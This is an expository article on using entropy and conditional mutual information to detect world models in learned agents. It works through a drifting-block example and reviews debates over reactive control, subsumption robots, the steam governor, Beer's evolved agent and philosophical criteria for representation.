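# Detecting internal world models in learned agents with information-theoretic measures

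## Agents, hidden states of the world and Shannon information

In robotics and machine learning, an agent is a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a program that plays a video game. A learned agent's inner workings come from training or simulated evolution rather than piece-by-piece design, so nobody can simply read off what they contain. Some learned agents may hold an internal model of the world, meaning information about their surroundings that their sensors are not currently supplying. Information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, can be used to look for such information and measure it in bits.

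The idea of an inner model predates the field of artificial intelligence. In 1943, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives before committing to one. Researchers still disagree about what such a model has to contain and how to detect one.

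### The loop between agent and environment

Four variables describe an agent and its environment. The environment state E is the world outside the agent, or whichever features of it an investigator chooses to study. The sensor state S is the sensors' current readings. The internal state M consists of the values inside the controller, the part of the agent that turns sensor readings into actions. These values may be memory bits or the activations of a neural network. The action A is the agent's output. *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (2013) gives the example of a robot, where S could be the grid of pixels from a camera and A a number that a motor controller converts into current.

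These variables form a circle. The environment state produces a sensor state. The controller combines the sensor state with its previous internal state to form a new one, which determines the action. The action and the present environment state together produce the next environment state. Ay and Löhr (2016), in *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent*, trace this circle to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who described the "function-circle" of an animal and its surroundings in the first half of the twentieth century. For each of the four steps, they assign a probability to every possible output given each input. This covers both noisy sensors and perfectly reliable ones, whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

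In this loop, the environment affects the internal state M only through the sensors S. If M contains information about the world that S does not currently supply, that information must have come from earlier sensor states, the agent's own earlier activity, or the training or evolution that shaped the controller.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. Ay and Löhr define it as the step from internal state to action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) defines it as a mapping from the whole sequence of past observations and actions to the next action, or to a probability for each available action.

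The location of M depends on the type of controller. A recurrent network reads its input one piece at a time and updates a fixed-size state after each piece, so this state is all it retains of the past. A transformer, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), has no recurrence and instead uses a mechanism called attention to access earlier pieces of its input directly whenever it processes a new one. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the computation that attention requires grows with the square of the input's length, while a recurrent layer has to compress everything into a fixed-size memory. Many newer language models interleave the two, and these hybrids have begun to challenge the pure transformer as the default, according to *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill,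 2026).

### Perceptual aliasing and the drifting block

An agent's sensors seldom capture everything that matters. Different environment states can produce the same sensor state, a problem called perceptual aliasing, which *Learning What to Memorize* (2021) traces to work by Whitehead and Ballard in 1991. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* lists "hidden state" and "incomplete perception" as other names for it, and gives the example of an agent trying to reach the printer in an office building. Two places both look like "hall" but require different moves. An agent that always makes the same move in "hall" will go wrong in one of them and can keep doing so forever. The survey puts the average number of steps to the printer at infinity for any fixed rule of this kind.

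A smaller world makes the calculations easy. It is a row of four cells whose ends join, so a block that leaves on the right comes back on the left. The block starts in any of the four cells with equal probability, then drifts one cell per time step, either always left or always right, also with equal probability. A fixed camera records one frame per step. Each frame shows only which cell the block occupies, so a frame with the block in cell 2 looks the same whichever way the block is drifting.

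Suppose the agent has to place a catcher in the cell that the block will enter next. An agent that acts only on the current frame has to guess, and will succeed half the time. If its controller also retains the previous frame, the agent can compare the two and choose the correct cell every time from the second frame onward.

Real systems face the same difficulty. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) point out in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* that a single screen of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not its velocity, and a player needs the direction of travel to position the paddle. Mnih and colleagues called the screens of Atari games "perceptually aliased" and dealt with this by stacking the last four frames into one input. Hausknecht and Stone instead fed their network one frame at a time and gave it a recurrent layer. They also made the game harder by blanking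 out each frame with probability one half. The network still played well, and individual units in the recurrent layer responded to events such as the ball bouncing off a wall or the agent missing it.

Stacking frames and adding a recurrent layer both recover the ball's motion, but stacking puts information about the past in S, while the recurrent layer puts it in M. Whether an agent "remembers" therefore depends partly on where the investigator draws the boundary between sensor and controller. That boundary is easy to draw for a robot with a camera but harder for some of the networks above.

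### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon's measure of uncertainty about a variable X is its entropy:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ [1 / p(x)]

The sum runs over the possible values x, and p(x) is the probability of x. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) describes one bit as the information gained from a fact that rules out half of the probability.

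In the block world, the direction of drift has two equally likely values, so its entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. The cell has four equally likely values and an entropy of 2 bits. Together, cell and direction have eight equally likely combinations and an entropy of 3 bits. Uncertainty is lower when some values are more likely than others. If nine blocks out of ten drifted left, the entropy of the direction would fall to about 0.47 bits, because guessing "left" every time would usually be right.

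Observing a second variable Y may reduce the uncertainty about X. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observation, and the mutual information is the size of the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either one. It is also symmetric, so Y carries as much information about X as X does about Y. Pinkard and Waller note that it has an advantage over the ordinary correlation coefficient because it measures statistical dependence of any form, not just linear relationships.

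Now let E be the direction of drift and S the current frame. Left and right are equally likely given any frame, so H(E|S) is still 1 bit and I(E;S) = 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The frame carries no information about the direction, which is a case of perceptual aliasing. If the controller also has a memory bit M, which it sets to "left" or "right" by comparing the last two frames, the bit determines the direction completely and I(E;M) = 1 bit. If noise flipped the bit one time in ten, I(E;M) would drop to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A memory that is right 90 percent of the time thus carries only about half of the available information, so figures in bits are not directly comparable with figures for accuracy.

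### Conditional mutual information

A high value of I(E;M) is weak evidence of a world model on its own, because the controller may only be copying its sensor input. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2012) gives the example of a digital camera, whose stored image corresponds closely to the scene but is fully determined by the sensor input. To find out whether internal states contain anything more, one has to condition on the sensor state and measure how much information M still provides about E.

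Conditional mutual information does this:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [p(x,y|z) / (p(x|z) p(y|z))]

*The Information Complexity of Decision Trees* (2026) describes the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) as the amount that one can expect to learn about X from Y when one already knows Z. It cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed H(X|Z), the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Marstaller and colleagues call one instance of it, I(E;M|S), R.

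The block world shows why the condition is necessary. Let E now include both the cell and the direction, 3 bits in total. The current frame supplies the cell, which accounts for 2 bits and leaves H(E|S) = 1 bit. Consider four controllers that differ only in what they store.

| Content of M | Information about E, in bits | Information about E with the current frame given, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
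| A copy of the current frame | 2 | 0 |
| The previous frame | 2 | 1 |
| One bit for the direction | 1 | 1 |

The copy of the current frame narrows eight combinations down to two, so its plain mutual information is I(E;M) = 3 − 1 = 2 bits. However, the copy adds no information to the frame itself, because H(E|S) and H(E|S,M) are both 1 bit and their difference is zero. The direction bit carries only half as much plain information as the copy, but none of that information is in the frame.

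The previous frame alone provides no information about the direction, for the same reason that the current frame provides none, but the two frames together determine it. So when E is only the direction, I(E;M) is 0 bits and I(E;M|S) is 1 bit. Conditioning on the sensors can therefore reveal information as well as remove it, and a search that examined internal states in isolation would miss this memory.

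The figures also depend on how the investigator defines E. If E had consisted of the cell alone, the frame would have left no uncertainty to reduce, and all four controllers would have scored zero in the right-hand column, including the two that make perfect catching possible.

### What "representation" and "world model" mean

Different groups in this field use two terms in different ways. *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018) describes two meanings of one of them, "representation". In machine learning, it is an encoding of the input data, typically a list of numbers that makes a task such as classification easier. In cognitive science, it is an internal stand-in for something in the world. The copied frame in the table is a representation in the machine-learning sense but a poor candidate for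 one in the cognitive-science sense. The direction bit is a better candidate because it stands in for something the frame does not show.

"World model" covers two kinds of information. A state estimate is information about how the world is now, including parts that the sensors cannot reach (e.g. "the block is in cell 2 and drifting left"). A transition model is information about how the world changes, with or without the agent's actions (e.g. "a block in cell 2 that drifts left will be in cell 1 at the next step"). In Yann LeCun's design for autonomous AI, outlined in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), the world model provides both. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise formally defines a world model as an internal state that the agent computes from its history of observations and actions, together with a probability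 distribution over what comes next given that state and the chosen action.

Other writers use the term more narrowly. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a predictive model of how an environment evolves and how that depends on an agent's actions, which emphasizes transitions. By contrast, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, do not require a world model to be able to simulate the results of actions. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner's network encodes the robot's state in a simplified floor plan of the living room. This can count as a world model on their criteria even if nothing in the network predicts where the robot will be next.

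An agent can have information about the current state of its world without having information about how that state changes, and vice versa. For example, a memory bit that records "left" does not contain the rule for where left-drifting blocks go. A controller could contain the rule for both directions but be unable to tell from a single frame which one applies. A report that a network "has a world model" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind of information was tested for.

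### Why good behaviour does not settle the matter

Good performance does not show that an agent has a world model. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every next position in a game of tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and it seems unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Quanta Magazine describes a less artificial case, in which a language model learned to give nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan without learning a coherent map of the streets. When researchers randomly blocked 1 percent of the streets, its performance fell sharply.

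The same confusion can arise with the drifting block. If an arrow painted on the block shows its direction in every frame, an agent with no memory will catch it every time. So will an agent that sees a plain block and stores the direction. Good performance therefore doesn't show whether an agent has an internal record of the world, and we need another way to tell.

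## Control without internal models: reactive agents and their limits

Some agents need no internal record of the world. In the 1980s and 1990s, a group of roboticists built machines that kept almost none, and concluded that most intelligent behaviour requires no world model. Their claim matters for detecting such models because a task that an agent can master without memory is poorly suited to revealing one.

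### What makes an agent reactive

The action of a reactive agent depends on the current sensor state and on nothing else that the controller holds. In terms of probabilities,

p(a|s,m) = p(a|s)

for every action a and every pair of sensor state s and internal state m that occurs. To someone who already knows s, learning m makes no difference to the odds of any action.

Conditional mutual information gives an equivalent definition. Between action and internal state, it is

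I(A;M|S) = Σ p(a,s,m) log₂ [p(a|s,m) / p(a|s)]

If the two probabilities always match, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the sum is zero. The sum is positive if the probabilities differ anywhere, so an agent is reactive exactly when I(A;M|S) = 0.

The agent that has to place a catcher where the drifting block will go next can store the direction of drift. Someone who sees only the current frame then has 1 bit of uncertainty about which side of the block the catcher will land on. The stored direction removes all of it, so I(A;M|S) = 1 bit. An agent that chooses the side by tossing a coin is just as unpredictable from the frame, but nothing in its controller reduces the uncertainty, so I(A;M|S) is zero. Reactive agents can thus behave randomly. They can also have memories, provided that these never affect their actions. An agent that stored the direction but still chose by coin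 toss would have an R of 1 bit and would be reactive.

In practice, M has to include only what the controller carries over from earlier moments. Noise in a network's hidden units also affects its actions, so counting that noise as part of M would make a network without memory appear to have it.

With a fixed camera, no reactive agent can catch the block more than half the time, however it is trained. When the frame shows cell 2, the block is equally likely to enter cell 1 or cell 3. Suppose the agent puts its catcher in cell 3 with probability q and in cell 1 otherwise. Its chance of success is ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for every q. The same calculation applies to the other three frames.

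The ceiling would be higher if one direction were more common, because the agent could always guess that direction. Boots and colleagues saw something similar when they evolved agents with simple neural networks to deal with ambiguous images. The agents responded to each image in a way that suited its probable source in the world where they had evolved. In worlds with different relationships between images and sources, they behaved anomalously.

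### Brooks's case against world models

Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the best-known advocate of robots without world models. At the time, most robots were designed to build a description of their surroundings, plan with it and only then act. Brooks attacked this design in "Intelligence without representation". In a companion paper, "Intelligence Without Reason" (Brooks, 1991), he argued that the architecture of computers had steered researchers towards the wrong model of thought, and that intelligence in biological systems is completely different.

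The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, breaks the argument down into five assumptions:

1. Behaviour divides into activities such as walking, navigating or collecting cans. Each has its own requirements for sensing and control, and several can run in parallel.
2. Engineers can build even a complex creature step by step, by making simple activities reliable and then adding harder ones on top.
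3. The world offers more of the information that these activities need than researchers had appreciated. A robot can treat the world as an external memory and consult it by sensing, so virtually no skill requires a world model.
4. The robot has to sample only a fraction of the world to find this information, and need not solve the general problem of vision.
5. The hardest problem is coordination. The designer has to arrange things so that the state of the world, together with a built-in order of priority, decides which activity runs at any moment.

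If all of this is true, a designer can do without representations by getting the control right.

Brooks called the resulting design the subsumption architecture. It consists of layers of small finite-state machines, which have a few internal states and switch between them when certain inputs arrive. Each machine uses only a little of the available data, perhaps 10 or 20 bits. Some connections carry messages that replace another machine's normal input or suppress its output, so one activity can take over from another without a central planner.

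Kirsh describes an insect-like robot that feeds on sugar and has to avoid slow predators. A "Move" module drives it forward when nothing is in the way. When an object looms ahead, a "Stop Short" module overrides the signals that other modules send to the motors until the object is gone, and then the robot moves again. Other modules make it feed near sugar or run from a predator. Its circuitry doesn't compare goals or predict the results of its actions, though to an observer the robot would seem to choose between goals.

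Such robots are not always reactive in the strict sense. A finite-state machine has a state, and a robot that keeps backing away for two seconds after a collision is responding to something its sensors no longer detect. Brooks did not object to this. A historical survey also titled *Intelligence without Representation* quotes a later clarification in which he rejects traditional representation schemes and explicit goals but allows "representations which are partial models of the world". The dispute was therefore more about how much robots' internal states had to contain than about whether robots could have them.

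Kirsh accepts that perception can replace a surprising amount of thought. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can choose each move from the shapes on the table, without planning ahead, because a correctly placed piece never gets in the way of a later one. This approach fails when the present scene contains too few cues. Someone making tea for guests has to work out how much water and how many cups to bring before pouring. Someone who hears that a friend has broken both legs will expect a person on crutches and can recognize the friend from far away. Kirsh also includes tasks that involve predicting other agents and taking precautions against dangers still out of sight.

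Much of this disagreement is about speed. Brooks held that retrieving and reasoning with organized memories takes too long for most real-world actions. Kirsh offers speech as a counterexample, since people choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds. This shows that people can access stored knowledge quickly, but not how often people or animals rely on it. Kirsh concedes that without actual retrieval times, both sides are relying on intuition.

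The later history of the field partly supports the critics. Looking back after 20 years, Marstaller and colleagues judged that the subsumption approach had achieved insect-level intelligence and then stalled. They note that the architecture becomes harder to develop as layers are added, and they think it stalled for lack of representation. The slow progress could have had other causes, though, and the idea of the world as an external memory has held up better than the architecture.

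### How movement makes an ambiguous view clear

The proof that a reactive agent cannot beat chance assumed a fixed camera. A camera mounted on the agent instead shows the block's position relative to the agent. The agent stands in one of the four cells and can move by up to one cell per time step while the block drifts. At the start, each relative position is equally likely for either direction of drift, so the first frame still gives no information about the direction.

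A simple reactive rule solves the problem. If the block is in a neighbouring cell, the agent moves one cell towards it; otherwise it stays put.

| Block's position in the frame | Agent's move | Next frame if the block drifts left | Next frame if the block drifts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cell as the agent | None | One cell to the left | One cell to the right |
| One cell to the left | Left | One cell to the left | One cell to the right |
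| One cell to the right | Right | One cell to the left | One cell to the right |
| Opposite cell | None | One cell to the right | One cell to the left |

By the third frame, a left-drifting block is always one cell to the agent's left and a right-drifting block one cell to its right. The agent then follows one cell behind, and the block stays in the same place in the frame. The frame now carries 1 bit of information about the block's direction, whereas the first frame carried none. To catch the block, the agent only has to put the catcher in the cell just beyond the block.

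Movement helps here because it depends on what the agent sees. If the agent instead moved one cell to the right at every step, regardless of the frame, each relative position would remain equally likely for both kinds of block, and every frame would be as ambiguous as the first.

*Power and Limits of Reactive Agents* (Nolfi, 2002) describes several ways in which reactive agents can exploit this freedom. An agent can steer towards views that are free of aliasing and away from the others. If it cannot avoid ambiguity entirely, it can seek views in which the patterns that require different responses overlap less. The agent's behaviour can also cause its sensor states to encode a useful feature of the world indirectly, as happens when the agent follows the block. Finally, useful behaviour can emerge from a long series of interactions between the agent and its environment, even though no single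 response would produce it.

Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005), in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, tested how far reactive control can go. They optimized agents with different types of neural controllers to sort simulated objects into categories when identical sensor states could require different responses. Agents with internal memory used it to handle this ambiguity. Reactive agents also coped, by using the environment as an external memory, and could organize their behaviour around stimuli that were no longer present, especially when their controllers could compute nonlinear functions of the sensor input. To work out the agents' strategies, the experimenters drew diagrams of how each sensor state led to the next, much like the table above.

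Movement can also make categories easier to learn. Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, emphasize that a robot generates its own sensor data by acting, and that coordinated action can turn a hard categorization problem into an easy one. Good performance on an ambiguous task is therefore weaker evidence of internal memory when the agent can choose what it looks at.

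### Memory held in the body or the world

In the moving-camera example, the agent's position serves as the memory. The agent's position relative to the block depends on the direction of drift, and its next frame shows that position. Information passes from the sensors to an action, from the action to the agent's position, and from there back to the sensors, so the controller doesn't have to store anything between steps.

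A mark in the world can do the same job. Suppose the camera is fixed again, but the agent can mark the cell where it sees the block, and the mark fades after one time step. The agent sees the block in cell 3 in the first frame and marks that cell. If the next frame shows the block in cell 2 and the mark in cell 3, the block must be drifting left, so the agent places its catcher in cell 1 and marks cell 2. The agent follows the same fixed rule at every step, and from the second frame onward it performs as well as an agent that stores the previous frame internally.

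Kirsh points out that people who blaze a trail use marks in place of memory. A walker who marks each path can follow a rule such as "go to the first visible landmark that has no mark" and never needs to recall the route. Animals can tell by scent whether they have been somewhere before. In environments where leaving marks is impractical, the traveller needs an internal record. Kirsh argues that a stored snapshot is not enough, because someone who turns back sees every object from the other side. The record therefore must not depend on the direction of view.

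External memory is also easy to lose. Suppose the camera on the moving agent fails for one frame after the agent has begun to follow the block. A reactive agent responds to a blank frame in the same way whichever direction the block is drifting. If it stays still, the block moves to the opposite cell in both cases. If it moves left or right, the block's relative position is again the same in both cases. The next frame therefore contains no information about the direction, and the agent has to start over, whereas an agent with a direction bit would still have the direction stored.

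External memory shows up in S and not in M, which affects the measures. An agent that follows the block without storing anything has an R of zero for the direction, as it should. However, an agent that followed the block and also stored its direction would get the same score, because the frame already reveals the direction and M adds no further information about it.

Nolfi also discusses intermediate cases, in which an agent's internal states record only its own earlier actions but can indirectly carry information about the environment. If the agent that follows the block stored its last move, that move would indicate the direction of drift once the pursuit had settled. The agent could then use this record of its own behaviour in place of a memory about the block, repeating the move during a blank frame to keep up.

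### The steam governor

On some accounts, a controller can have an internal state that affects its actions without representing anything. The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued this in 1995 with the example of the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* credits the example with inspiring a revolution in cognitive science.

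The governor has a vertical spindle that the engine's flywheel turns, and two hinged arms with a weight at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms swing outward and upward. A linkage connects the arms to the throttle valve, so as they rise the valve closes, less steam reaches the engine, and the engine slows down. The arms then fall and the valve opens again. With θ for the angle of the arms and ω for the speed of the engine, the motion of the arms follows

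d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here n is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r is the friction constant. The first term drives the arms outward, and the other two come from gravity and friction. At a steady speed fast enough to lift the arms, they settle where cos θ = g/(l n²ω²), so the angle is wider when the engine runs faster.

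A computer could also control the engine by repeatedly measuring its speed, comparing it with a target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. Van Gelder argued that the governor has no such separate steps and no symbols to manipulate. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine influence each other continuously, and he denied that one represents the other. *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (van Gelder, 1998) extended this argument to minds, defending the claim that "cognitive agents are dynamical systems" as an open empirical hypothesis. A dynamical system here means anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed law.

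By the definition above, the governor is not reactive. The arms take time to rise and fall, so their angle depends on the engine's speed a moment ago as well as its current speed. If S is engine speed, M is arm angle and A is valve opening, then I(A;M|S) is greater than zero whenever the speed fluctuates. Evidence for van Gelder's claim therefore does not necessarily support the separate claim that an agent can do without internal state, or vice versa.

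William Bechtel objected in 1998 that the angle does represent the engine's speed, since the linkage uses the angle in place of the speed to set the valve. An admirer of van Gelder's argument conceded in the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) that Bechtel might have a point. In *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, Baltieri and colleagues (2020) described the governor in terms of active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways to reduce errors of prediction. They value this description as a mathematical tool for modelling. But if an observer can describe even a steam governor as making predictions, being able to describe a system this way is little evidence of what is inside it.

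### Beer's agent and its critics

The governor is also far from anything one would call a mind. Wheeler suggests in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers* that the most compelling support for the dynamical view comes from research on autonomous agents embedded in a world. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses one that became a test case, a simulated agent that catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds.

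The agent moves left and right along the ground and looks up through seven distance sensors, which cover an angle of 30 degrees. Its network has seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons. Each neuron's state changes gradually in response to its inputs, at a rate set by a time constant, so traces of earlier input persist for a while. Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the connections, which varies the settings of many controllers and favours those that perform best. After 80 generations, the best agent scored an average of 97 percent over 10,000 random trials.

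This agent first centres the object in its view and then scans back and forth across it. With a circle, the scans narrow until the agent is directly underneath. With a diamond, the agent eventually makes a large move away. The scanning probably magnifies the small differences that its coarse sensors can pick up. Beer tried other shapes and found that the agent responds mainly to width. It catches objects up to about 33 units wide and avoids most wider ones. The circles it evolved with were 30 units wide and the diamonds about 42.

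Beer also swapped a circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments during the fall. The agent's commitment to catching or avoiding came and went, and became stable only when the movement was almost complete. Beer found no circle or corner detectors in the network, and no combination of interneurons that represented width. The same interneurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. In Beer's view, their activity shapes what the agent does next and how it responds to later input, but does not encode features of the object.

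Beer accepts that the agent's internal states matter. The same sensor input can have different effects depending on the network's state when it arrives, so the agent is not reactive. But every physical system has internal states, and Beer argues that if "representation" means only a state that correlates with something outside, the theory that minds work by manipulating representations loses its empirical force.

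The experiment's obvious weakness is that the object is always in view. The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio had argued in 1994 that sceptics about representation were choosing convenient problems. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it requires an agent to deal with things that are absent, imaginary or merely possible, or with things that share an abstract property but have little in common physically. Success without representations on other problems would then be little evidence that an agent could solve representation-hungry ones the same way. Beer admits that this criticism has some truth, and mentions work to extend the approach to tasks involving short-term memory and selective attention.

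*Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents* (Mirolli, 2012) later tested the criticism with agents of the same kind. Mirolli counted an internal state as a representation if it stands in for something, and looked for such states in two versions of a categorization task. The first version produced none, but agents with no internal states could also perform well on it, so the absence of representations meant little. After a simple change made the task more representation-hungry, the agents' internal states did qualify as representations.

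This undermines any general conclusion from Beer's analysis, though the analysis still holds for that particular network. Whether representations evolve appears to depend on what the task demands, and a memoryless agent is a useful control for finding out what it demands. For a similar reason, Marstaller and colleagues gave the agents in their own block-catching task a blind spot, which makes many single sensor readings ambiguous.

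## When an internal state counts as a representation

Bechtel found a representation in a steam governor, while Beer found none in a simulated agent with 14 neurons, partly because they applied different standards. Philosophers argue mainly over four possible requirements for an internal state to count as a representation: that it carry information about something, stand in for that thing when the senses do not supply it, have a use within the system, and be capable of being wrong. Artiga (2026) contrasts liberal views with stricter ones that require a more sophisticated mechanism. On liberal views, even a detector, which a specific stimulus triggers to produce a particular downstream effect, can be a representation.

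Four cases show how much the choice of standard matters. A digital camera stores a picture. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with the temperature and switches a furnace on or off. A tree adds a ring to its trunk each year. A traveller walks through a town using a memorized map.

### Carrying information

Many accounts build on the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that a representation carries information about what it represents. Bechtel (1998) explains in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that "information" here means reliable covariation, usually produced by a causal process, as when the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature.

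All four cases meet this condition. The picture varies with the scene, the strip with the temperature and the rings with the tree's age, and the traveller would have memorized something else if the town had been laid out differently. The tides also vary with the position of the moon, but in *Being There* (1997) the philosopher Andy Clark denied that they represent the moon, because neither design nor evolution gave them the purpose of carrying information about it. Shores (2013) summarizes Clark's discussion in *Andy Clark. 8.2 of Being There, “What is this Thing Called Representation?”*.

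Covariation may not even be necessary for representation. Bechtel discusses Ruth Millikan's argument about things that rarely or never do what they are for. Suppose engineers build an alarm to detect radiation leaks, but no leak ever happens and every alarm is false. The alarms still represent leaks, but they carry no information about them in Shannon's sense. If E is the presence of a leak and there never is one, then H(E) = 0, so the mutual information between E and any instrument's output is also zero.

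The traveller example has a similar problem. The layout of a single town does not vary, so an investigator who watched the traveller only there would measure zero bits of information about the layout in the traveller's memory, however good that memory was. To measure a positive amount, the investigator would have to compare travellers in many towns with different layouts.

Bechtel accepts Millikan's point and concludes that a state's function for its user makes it a representation, though researchers often find it through covariation. In 1959, Lettvin and colleagues found cells in the frog's retina that fire more when small, blob-like shapes move across their field of view. The firing covaries with moving blobs as well as with bugs, so researchers could not tell from covariation alone which description to choose. They regard the cells as bug detectors because the frog responds to the firing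 in ways that suit catching bugs.

### Standing in for what is absent

There is near consensus that representations are states that stand in for something else, according to Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, but no settled view of what standing in requires. John Haugeland gave an influential answer in 1991, with three requirements:

1. The system coordinates its behaviour with features of the environment that are not always reliably present to it.
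2. When such a feature is absent, something else stands in for it and guides behaviour in its place.
3. The stand-in belongs to a general scheme, in which related states can stand in for other things in a systematic way.

Shores illustrates these requirements with simple cases. A plant that turns its leaves towards the sun fails the first because the sun itself controls the movement. Gastric juices flow at the sight of food, before the meal reaches the stomach, but they fail the third because they belong to no wider scheme. A solar panel that follows the sun's calculated positions without detecting the sun does better on all three.

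Clark considered Haugeland's requirements too strict. Some neurons in a rat's brain encode which way its head is pointing, and they do so within a general scheme, but they may not work without a continuous stream of signals from the rat's body. Clark still wanted to call them representations because their function is to carry this information to other parts of the brain. Clark thought that simple responses to the environment shade gradually into representation as they become more complex and systematic. On this view, creatures that can use their inner codes when the thing represented is completely absent are the clearest cases, but not the only ones.

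Marstaller and colleagues cite both philosophers in support of their definition, but R, the information that internal states carry about the environment beyond the current sensors, captures only part of what either meant by representation. It does not require the information to guide behaviour or to belong to a general scheme. R is also a stricter criterion than Clark's in the case of the rat, because if S includes the signals from the rat's body, the neurons may add almost no information to them, leaving R close to zero. Marstaller and colleagues also state that information about imagined worlds does not count towards R, which excludes the abilities that Clark thought made a creature most obviously a representer.

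Conditioning on the current sensors excludes a camera's picture of whatever is in front of the lens, as intended, but it doesn't exclude records of the past. Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a garden and then turns the camera towards a blank wall. The memory card still holds information about the garden that the sensor no longer supplies, so R is positive if E includes the garden's layout.

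A tree's rings also record the past, but a tree has no behaviour for them to guide. The thermostat fails the stand-in condition because its strip responds only to the present temperature. Only the traveller clearly meets this condition, because the traveller can plan tomorrow's walk from a hotel room.

### Use, and Ramsey's demand for an explanation

Marstaller and colleagues' second reason for excluding the camera is that it does not learn from taking a picture in any way that will affect its future states. In their view, what a system represents depends on its goals, and a camera has none. This leads to the third condition, which is that something uses the state. Bechtel describes representation as a relation between what is represented, the state that represents it, and a user that acts or thinks by means of that state.

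The users of the camera's pictures and the tree's rings are photographers and foresters, who are outside the camera and the tree. The thermostat contains its own user, the switch that controls the furnace. Most theorists also require that carrying the information be the state's function. On the usual analysis, the state must exist because of selection, either biological or social. The thermostat meets this requirement too, since people make thermostats with such strips because the strips respond to temperature.

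William Ramsey thinks this still makes representation too easy. In *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey (2007) sets what he calls the job description challenge. Anyone who says a physical system contains representations has to explain what these states do that makes them representations, and how their content (what they are about and how they represent it as being) is relevant to that role. Ramsey compares this to a theory that says an organ contains a pump, when the part it describes only absorbs a chemical and so works as a sponge.

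Meeting the challenge requires explaining how a state serves as a representation, as well as why it has its content. A compass needle carries information about direction because it lines up with magnetic north, and it serves as a representation because hikers steer by it. Someone could understand the first fact without knowing the second. Being able to describe a system in terms of representations is also not enough, since one can describe even a rock as believing that it should stay still. Grush (2008), in a review that shares the title of Ramsey's book, *Representation Reconsidered*, says that the description must give some non-trivial explanatory advantage.

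Ramsey argues that detectors fail this standard. The thermostat's strip is a link in a causal chain from air temperature to furnace, and calling it a representation explains nothing more about how it works. The immune system also responds reliably to infections, but nobody thinks its function is to represent them. If every detector counted as a representation, the theory that minds use representations would mean little more than that specific conditions trigger specific mental states.

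Ward cites several philosophers who find Ramsey's dismissal of detectors too quick. Robert Rupert, for example, argues that detectors can be genuine representations when they are part of a cognitive system, and that the scientific term "representation" need not match the everyday idea.

Ramsey does accept as representations internal models that a system uses like a map or a simulation. He finds them in classical programs that manipulate symbols but mostly not in theories based on neural networks, and he suspects that minds may turn out not to be representational. Grush objects that the kind of representation and the kind of architecture are separate matters. Models from control theory, for instance, predict the effects of motor commands without resembling classical programs, and they meet Ramsey's own standard. This objection seems right, so one has to examine a particular network to find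 out whether it contains such a model.

Deep networks trivially contain representations in the machine-learning sense, but that does not mean their inner parts correspond to parts of the world. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, finds no good reason to assume that such a correspondence generally holds in detail.

### Structural representations

The relations between points on a map mirror the relations between places in a town, so the map does more than vary with the town. Philosophers call an internal state that works this way a structural representation, and many see it as the best answer to Ramsey. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) argue in *Structural representations* that such a state is explanatory because its similarity to the world causes the system to succeed.

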